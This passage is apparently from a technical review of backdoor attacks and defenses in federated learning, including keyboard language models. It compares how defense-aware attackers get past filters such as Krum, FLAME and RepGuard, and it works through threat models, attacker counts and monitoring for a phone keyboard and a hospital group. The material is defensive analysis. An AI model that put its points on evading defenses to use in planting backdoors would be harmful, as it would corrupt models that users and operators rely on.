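Krum was always the easiest to break. The order of FLAME and Multi-Metrics varied, so neither is reliably harder to break. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that FLAME lasted longer on MNIST because an easy task and a small network leave less room to hide a backdoor.

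### What the attacker and the server had

The test assumes that the attacker sees every honest client's update before sending its own, which no ordinary attacker does. Fenaux and colleagues defend this assumption by comparing it to cryptography, where designers assume a very powerful attacker so that a system that survives is also safe against weaker ones. But a defense that fails this test may still stop an attacker who has to guess what the honest clients sent.

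One attacker in 20 could be a single dishonest hospital, but it would be an enormous share of a network of phones.

The server also had an unusual advantage in its 2,000 clean images. Krum and FLAME don't need such images, so part of the improvement comes from this extra data. Fine-tuning alone still failed against one attacker, so the images weren't enough by themselves.

A more serious problem is that Fenaux and colleagues didn't design new attacks for the combined defenses. They reused the attacks on each filter or bound, arguing that the best such attack makes the largest deviation that can get through, and that this deviation is also the hardest for fine-tuning to remove. Their argument holds only if a backdoor's survival depends on size alone. The analysis in *FL-WBC* suggests that direction matters too, because honest training hardly corrects changes in some directions. An attack designed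 against both parts of a combined defense might therefore do better.

Fenaux and colleagues also had a stake in the result, since they proposed the combined defenses. Their main results are averages of three runs, and they don't report how much the runs varied.

### Attacks that nobody ran

*Hammer and Anvil* states in its introduction that its attacks break 13 defenses with at most four malicious clients, but Fenaux and colleagues ran only seven of the 13 attacks they designed, including two on versions of median-of-means. They expect the other six to work as well.

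For two of the six, they base the expectation on a component they had already broken. One of the two combines FoolsGold with Krum. FoolsGold can't detect a lone attacker, and a lone attacker was enough to break Krum. This is a good argument against that combination, but Fung and colleagues had proposed combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, which averages several updates and may behave differently.

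The evidence is weaker for AlignIns, MARS, MASA and BART-FL. Fenaux and colleagues reason that these defenses work on similar principles to Krum and Multi-Metrics. But AlignIns checks the signs of important weights, MARS examines individual neurons, and MASA measures how models behave when the server tries to make them unlearn the ordinary task. All four would quite possibly fail, but these experiments don't show that.

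MESAS, another defense designed with informed attackers in mind, is also missing from the tests because its code isn't public.

### Client-side defenses

Client-side defenses are the hardest to keep secret, because the server has to send the instructions to clients, including malicious ones. In FedBAP, for example, the server sends every client the factor that sets the defense's strength. An attacker who controls one client could learn which defense is running and how strong it is. In their threat model, Yan and colleagues let malicious clients see the global model in every round and coordinate with one another, but don't mention whether those clients know about the defense.

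Few studies test defenses against an attacker who knows them. Fenaux and colleagues didn't test any client-side defenses. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of distributed attacks, and the only client-side defense their review lists by name is FLIP, in one study. Another study tested 15 defenses that the review doesn't name.

*FL-WBC* argues that no effective attack can adapt to its defense because attackers can't see honest clients' data or predict which clients the server will choose and what random noise those clients will add. But an attacker may only need a backdoor that survives typical noise of that size, and the paper reports no experiment that tests this. Its appendix describes a stronger attack based on the same analysis as the defense, but the main tests use an existing attack.

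Those tests also involved specific images that the attacker wanted the model to mislabel, not a trigger that works on any image. In one of them, half the clients in each attack round were malicious, and the server used the median. The median alone didn't remove the effect of the attack. With FL-WBC added, the effect disappeared within one round when the data was even and within five when it was uneven, and accuracy fell by less than 7 percent. This combination is interesting because it pairs a bound with a kind of repair, as the framework recommends, and doesn't require clean data on the server, though an informed attacker might still defeat it.

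FLIP has been tested against an attacker who knew about it. The test of Lachnit and Karame's training settings was somewhat more thorough, because the attackers searched for their own best settings in response. But they searched only over training settings, so a different kind of attack might do better. Neither test gave the attacker the honest clients' updates, which makes the results hard to compare with those for Krum or FLAME.

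### A defense-aware attacker in intrusion detection

In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) tested an informed attacker on models that classify network traffic. The trigger, a fixed amount added to certain measurements, makes the model label malicious traffic as benign. Their server-side defense, RepGuard, trains a reference model on at least 1,024 clean examples. It compares each client's model with this reference on internal representations, predictions and accuracy, and keeps the most similar clients.

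The informed attacker tried to plant the backdoor while making its model look normal to this kind of filter. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, averaged over six runs.

| Defense | Ordinary attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 79.4 |
| FLTrust | 57.7 | 45.4 |
| RepGuard | 39.8 | 38.7 |

Trying harder to look normal didn't help the attacker either. ASR against RepGuard stayed between 39 and 44 percent as the setting that controls this effort varied over a 40-fold range. Tusar and Sazid explain that looking normal conflicts with planting a backdoor. This is plausible because raising the setting also slightly lowered average ASR when there was no defense.

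This is weak evidence that RepGuard withstands informed attackers. The difference between the two attackers was not significant ($p = 0.90$), but results varied widely from run to run. If the two sets of runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 14 points, so the test could easily have missed a 20-point increase. Tusar and Sazid also acknowledge that their attacker is weaker than recent attacks that change their triggers or use none.

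The strength of the trigger mattered much more than knowledge of the defense. With a weak trigger, the attack success rate was 10 percent with RepGuard, 23 percent with FLTrust and 40 percent with no defense. With a trigger four times as strong, it was close to 100 percent in all three cases. A stronger trigger could be easier to notice in the traffic, but none of these defenses checks for that.

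The defender's knowledge can also distort a test. When Tusar and Sazid let RepGuard check clients' models with the attacker's exact trigger, the attack success rate fell from 49 to 12 percent. They argue that much of the earlier success of such defenses depended on this unrealistic advantage.

Three runs may be too few. An early version with three runs suggested a large, significant advantage for a variant of RepGuard over FLTrust on one dataset, but the difference was no longer significant with six runs.

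### FedLSG

*FedLSG* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested informed attacks on models of graphs, such as networks of papers linked by citations. The trigger is a small group of extra nodes and links. In FedLSG's defense, clients reduce the influence of suspicious links, partly with a small language-model component, and the server gives less weight to suspicious clients with help from a full language model.

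In the main tests, where 12 of 20 clients were malicious, FedLSG's ASR ranged from zero to 32.3 percent, depending on the attack and dataset. In another test, the attacker knew the whole defense and optimized its triggers against it. Zhou and colleagues describe the result as a "slight increase in ASR" and show it in a figure, but don't give the numbers.

The FedLSG paper also reports that FedLSG under informed attack did better than most rival defenses did under ordinary attack. The comparison puts FedLSG at a disadvantage, which makes the result more persuasive. But the underlying figures need checking. For one attack on the Pubmed citation network, FedLSG's ASR is 32.3 percent in one table and 42.3 percent in another that appears to describe the same setting. A ten-point error could be larger than the slight increase in ASR under informed attack.

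The attacker also had full knowledge but could change only its clients' data. In the published algorithm, each client calculates the weight the server should give its update and uploads that number with the update. A fully malicious client could lie about this weight, which the informed test doesn't cover. In a real system, the server would need to calculate the weights itself.

### Which defenses can be ranked

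A ranking is firmest when one defense has clearly failed, because the other can't do much worse. With eight attackers, ASR was 98.3 percent for FLAME alone, so even an attack that always succeeded against FLAME with fine-tuning would make the combination only 1.7 percentage points worse. The combination is therefore the safer choice against this kind of attacker for a server that already has clean data and can accept the loss of accuracy.

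| Comparison | Ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Krum, FLAME or Multi-Metrics, with and without fine-tuning | Better with fine-tuning | Each fails almost completely alone with eight attackers |
| FLAME or Multi-Metrics against Krum | Krum is weaker | One attacker broke Krum in all three settings |
| FLAME against Multi-Metrics | None | The order changes with the data |
| Krum, norm clipping and fine-tuning, each alone | None | One attacker broke each of them |
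| The three successful combinations | None | Each faced a different attack, and the order changes with the data |
| AlignIns or MARS against any other defense | None | Nobody ran the attacks designed for them |
| Client-side against server-side defenses | None | No shared test with an informed attacker |
| RepGuard against FLTrust | None | The difference is small compared with the variation between runs |
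| FedLSG against the image defenses | None | Different data, and an attacker with less control |

Krum ranks below FLAME only when the attacker knows the defense and few clients are malicious. With eight malicious clients, both defenses fail almost completely. In BackFed's fixed-patch test on CIFAR-10, where the attacker didn't know the defense, Krum did much better than FLAME.

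## Choosing a defense for a given system

No defense performs best in every comparison, so choosing one for a real system mostly means eliminating unsuitable candidates, then running local tests on the rest. The first three steps below need no experiments and usually rule out most candidates.

1. Decide who might attack and how many clients they could control. Treat attackers who can only change a client's data separately from those who control its software, because anyone who controls the software can ignore the rules that clients are supposed to follow.
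2. List what the server may see and hold, such as single updates or only sums, a history for each client, clean examples, and reports from clients.
3. Strike out every defense that can't run under those conditions.
4. Of those left, prefer the ones that somebody has tested with similar data, triggers, numbers of clients and shares of attackers.
5. Test two or three finalists and plain averaging on a copy of the system, with an attacker who knows the defense and its settings.
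6. Decide how much accuracy the system can afford to lose, both on average and for the clients it serves worst.
7. Plan how to monitor the model and how to go back to an earlier one.

The answer to step 2 can differ between models at the same company. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe more than twenty models for Google's keyboard. They trained only two of them with secure aggregation, and that training was notably slower. Secure aggregation also requires devices to stay online through several exchanges of messages, which has limited its use, according to Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*.

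In step 6, the benefit of a defense has to be weighted by the probability of an attack, because the accuracy loss occurs whether or not there is one. Suppose a model reads 100,000 scans a year and a defense lowers its accuracy by 2 points, causing 2,000 more errors. Suppose also that a backdoor would affect 500 scans a year, that the defense would cut its success rate from 95 to 15 percent, and that the chance of an attack is one in ten. The defense would prevent 400 errors a year if an attack occurred, or 40 a year on average. The defense is therefore worth using only if an error chosen by an attacker does at least 50 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

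### How many clients an attacker could control

Most experiments assume far more attackers than a large phone system is likely to face. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) put the realistic maximum at about 0.1 percent of clients for attackers who only poison data, and 0.01 percent for attackers who break into phones and alter the updates. To control a quarter of the phones running a keyboard with a billion installations, an attacker would have to buy 250 million phones at about $25 each or take over other people's. The attacker would also have to avoid anti-malware services and keep up with changes to the training software. An insider who could reach that many phones could probably control the server too.

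These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised phones, and later research has not settled on them. For example, *XFED* (2026) simulates 10,000 clients and varies the malicious share from 1 to 30 percent.

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that phone systems are highly robust, but they tested attacks that try to ruin the whole model, which take more attackers than a backdoor does. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 clients in 80,000, or 0.01 percent, to backdoor an undefended word predictor, so even the lower of the two limits allows enough attackers. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) reports that less than 1 percent of clients was enough on text tasks, and that its attack also worked against differential privacy and limits on update size.

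Percentages can also make a small system look safer than it is. In a population of a billion phones, 0.1 percent is a million, which would cost $25 million. But Google trains separate keyboard models for each language and region, and Xu and colleagues estimate the population for European Portuguese at 830,000. In that population, 0.1 percent is 830 phones, which would cost about $21,000, excluding engineering.

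### A phone keyboard with 100,000 clients

Suppose a company trains a next-word predictor on 100,000 phones, samples 100 per round, and uses secure aggregation. If an attacker controls 0.1 percent of the phones, the probability that a round includes at least one of them is

$$1-\binom{99{,}900}{100}\Big/\binom{100{,}000}{100}\approx 0.095$$

The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Malicious share | Phones | Cost at $25 each | Rounds with an attacker | Average interval between them |
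|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | $250 | 1.0% | 100 rounds |
| 0.1% | 100 | $2,500 | 9.5% | 10 rounds |
| 1% | 1,000 | $25,000 | 63% | 1.6 rounds |

The interval between an attacker's turns matters because honest training erases backdoors. In the Neurotoxin experiments on Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50 percent success after 11 honest rounds. An attacker with 100 phones would return about that often, so the backdoor might never fade completely. An attacker with 10 phones would return only about every 100 rounds, leaving more time for honest training to remove the backdoor. This is only a rough guide, since a backdoor planted in a single round may be weaker.

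The calculation also assumes that every phone is equally likely to take part, which was not true of Google's older system. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed to a Japanese model over 38 days. Phones that were available more often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to be selected. If all 100 malicious phones were among the 24 percent that contributed, attackers would appear in about 34 percent of rounds instead of 9.5 percent.

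Secure aggregation rules out defenses that inspect individual updates, including Krum, FLAME and FoolsGold. FoolsGold would have little to compare anyway, because two or more attackers would appear together in only about 0.5 percent of rounds. FLIP, client-side patching and FedBAP are also unsuitable because they search for patches in images. The remaining options are limits on update size, noise, changes to how honest clients train, and checks of the combined model.

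In Google's keyboard system, each phone clips its own update, and Xu and colleagues state that their privacy guarantee holds for well-behaved clients. Clipping on the phone still works against attackers who only poison the phone's data, and they are the more numerous kind. An attacker who controls the app, however, can skip the clipping unnoticed, and stopping that requires a cryptographic proof of each update's length.

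With a clipping limit of 5, which Xu and colleagues chose for British English, one attacker can move the average by at most 0.05. The company would expect about 300 malicious updates in 3,000 rounds. With a server learning rate of 1, these could move the model by a total of 15, but only if they all pushed in the same direction and honest training undid none of it. The company would have to test whether that is enough to plant a backdoor.

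The small number of phones per round limits how much noise the server can add. Google's server adds noise with a standard deviation of 7 times the clipping limit to the sum of at least 6,500 updates, which becomes about 0.0011 times the limit for each weight in the average. With 100 phones, the same noise would be 65 times as large in the average. To keep the average as accurate as Google's, the company could add noise of only about 0.11 times the limit to the sum, which might weaken a backdoor but would give far less privacy.

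A reasonable first choice combines clipping with proofs of length, a little noise, a higher learning rate on the phones, and a check of each new model before release. Lachnit and Karame also recommend more passes through the data, but this could make more phones drop out. In Google's Japanese run, 6.5 million phones received work at least once but never finished it.

Evidence for this combination is limited. The closest benchmark task is next-word prediction on Reddit comments, for which Dao and colleagues use 83,293 clients, with 100 participating in each round. But they assume that 10 percent of clients are malicious, which puts about ten attackers in every round instead of one in every ten rounds. They also report no results for defenses on this task. Lachnit and Karame tested only on images.

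The company could repeat the Reddit task with 83 malicious clients who know the clipping limit. It should compare plain averaging, two clipping limits, and each limit with noise and a higher learning rate, using both a rare phrase and a common one as triggers. The test should run for thousands of rounds, because the usual attack period of 300 rounds would contain only about 29 poisoned rounds, or 3 if 0.01 percent of clients were malicious. The company should also measure accuracy separately for people who write in less common dialects.

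### If training moves into protected hardware

Google has since replaced this design for some keyboard models. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates, and servers train the model inside protected hardware that hides the data from the operator. One run began after 17.8 million uploads had arrived over about six days, and it used all of them evenly.

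Daly and colleagues built this system for privacy, but it would change the choice of backdoor defense. A malicious phone could still send poisoned data, but it couldn't enlarge its update or skip clipping, because the phone no longer computes the update. The training program could in principle also compare separate updates without showing them to the operator, which would make filters possible again. However, Google publishes the program in a public log for outsiders to check, so attackers could read the defense too. A defense for such a system should therefore work even against attackers who know how it operates, although the program can load some of its settings privately.

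### Twenty hospitals

Suppose instead that 20 hospitals train a model to read scans. Each has about 5,000 labeled scans, patients differ between hospitals, and every hospital takes part in every round. The hospitals let the server see each one's update separately, and they have assembled a shared set of 4,000 clean scans.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider manipulated updates unlikely in such a group, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how often hospitals' systems are compromised. If one hospital is compromised, 5 percent of the clients are malicious and the attacker takes part in every round. The group should plan for one malicious hospital and test its defense against two.

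The clean scans make it possible to combine a filter or limit with fine-tuning, which held up well against informed attackers in Fenaux and colleagues' 20-client tests. The table gives their results on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 images with eight attackers, next to the number of hospitals that would contribute to each round.

| Defense, with fine-tuning | Hospitals whose updates count | ASR | Accuracy |
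|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | 19.9% | 73.3% |
| Multi-Metrics | 6 | 37.9% | 74.3% |
| FLAME | At least 11 | 12.6% | 70.1% |
| Norm clipping | 20 | Not tested | Not tested |

Krum and Multi-Metrics accept updates from so few hospitals that the model could serve unusual patients badly. Suppose one hospital holds 400 of the group's 500 scans of a rare disease, and a filter rejects its update in every round. The model would learn the disease only from the other 100 scans and any in the clean set. If it then detected 60 percent of cases instead of 90, it would miss 30 more of every 100 people with the disease.

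Norm clipping with fine-tuning never rejects a hospital, so it is a good first candidate. On evenly divided images, the ASR did not exceed 50 percent until there were four attackers, more than this group expects. But 50 percent is a very loose standard for a medical model, and uneven data could weaken the defense. FLAME with fine-tuning is the natural alternative if clipping fails the local test.

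The group could also use FLAME's filter only to flag unusual updates, without removing them. If the filter repeatedly flags the same hospital, someone can call and ask whether its patients, scanners or software have changed. This is practical with 20 known members but not with 100,000 anonymous phones.

The clean set should include unusual patients, because fine-tuning moves the model toward whatever that set contains. Fenaux and colleagues found almost no benefit from clean data beyond 4 percent of the total, so 4,000 scans should be enough if they are representative. Each hospital could supply 200, but a malicious hospital would then supply 5 percent of the set, so independent radiologists should check all the labels.

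The published tests used small pictures of animals and vehicles or handwritten digits, so they don't show how these defenses handle real differences between hospitals. The group should first train without an attack and record how often the filter flags each hospital and how accurate the model is for its patients. It should then simulate an attacker using each hospital's data in turn, because a backdoor may be easier to hide among unusual patients. With two triggers, such as a small mark and the typical look of one scanner's images, this takes 40 runs per defense, not counting repeats.

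The group also needs enough test scans. If none of 300 independent triggered scans gets the attacker's label, the group can be 95 percent confident that the true ASR for that trigger is below about 1 percent. With only 30 scans, the same result gives an upper bound of about 10 percent.

### Monitoring and rollback

Ordinary quality checks are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Google tests keyboard models on live users before launch, and Daly and colleagues describe a test with 3.5 million phones in each group that measured typing speed and how often people changed words. This would reveal a generally bad model, but not one that suggests an attacker's chosen words after a rare phrase. The keyboard company should also keep a list of phrases that an attacker might want to control, such as those about medicines, banks and election candidates, and compare each new model's suggestions with those from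 the last one. This takes almost no effort, though the list won't contain every possible trigger.

Secure aggregation still allows some monitoring of update sizes. In one method Xu and colleagues use, each phone reports whether its update is shorter than a limit, and the server sees only a noisy total. With their settings, the noise has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. One attacker among 100 phones can change the result by only 1 point, so the method can reveal a large change across many phones but not a lone attacker.

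Keeping old models takes little storage. A keyboard model with 2.4 million weights takes up about 9.6 megabytes, so saving every tenth model over 3,000 rounds requires 2.9 gigabytes. If somebody discovers a trigger, the company can test the saved models with it and return to one from before the backdoor first appeared. It should test all 300 because a backdoor's success rate can dip and then recover.

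The hospitals can keep every update as well. For a model with 11 million weights, 200 rounds of updates from 20 hospitals take up about 176 gigabytes. If the hospitals identify a malicious member, they can use the stored updates to try to remove its influence.

Going back to an earlier model doesn't remove the attacker, so the operator has to exclude the malicious clients or change the defense before training resumes. Otherwise, the attacker will probably insert the backdoor again. Retraining also takes time. The English keyboard model that Daly and colleagues tested took three weeks to train, and the production model before it took two months.

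Privacy rules can limit rollback too. In Google's new system, a program that releases a model every 10 rounds and fails during round 206 can restart from any of rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier. Repeating earlier rounds with new random noise would reveal more about people's data. The operator could still return phones to an older released model, but training further from that model would probably require a new run with its own privacy budget. The keys to the uploaded data also expire, after 30 days in one example.

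### Signs that a defense is failing

- The filter rejects the same honest clients in most rounds, or rejects about as many updates in tests without an attacker as in tests with one.
- Average accuracy stays the same while accuracy for one hospital, dialect or class falls.
- A new model changes its answers on a few related inputs much more than on everything else.
- The share of updates that reach the clipping limit changes suddenly without a new app version or a change in the training settings.
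- Fine-tuning has to move the model further each round to reach the same accuracy on clean data.
- In repeated tests on a copy of the system, a planted backdoor lasts longer than it did before launch.
- The defense works only after somebody retunes it for each new attack.

Most of these signs can also have harmless causes, such as a new scanner or a change in how people type. The operator should pause releases while it investigates and keep using the last model that passed its checks.
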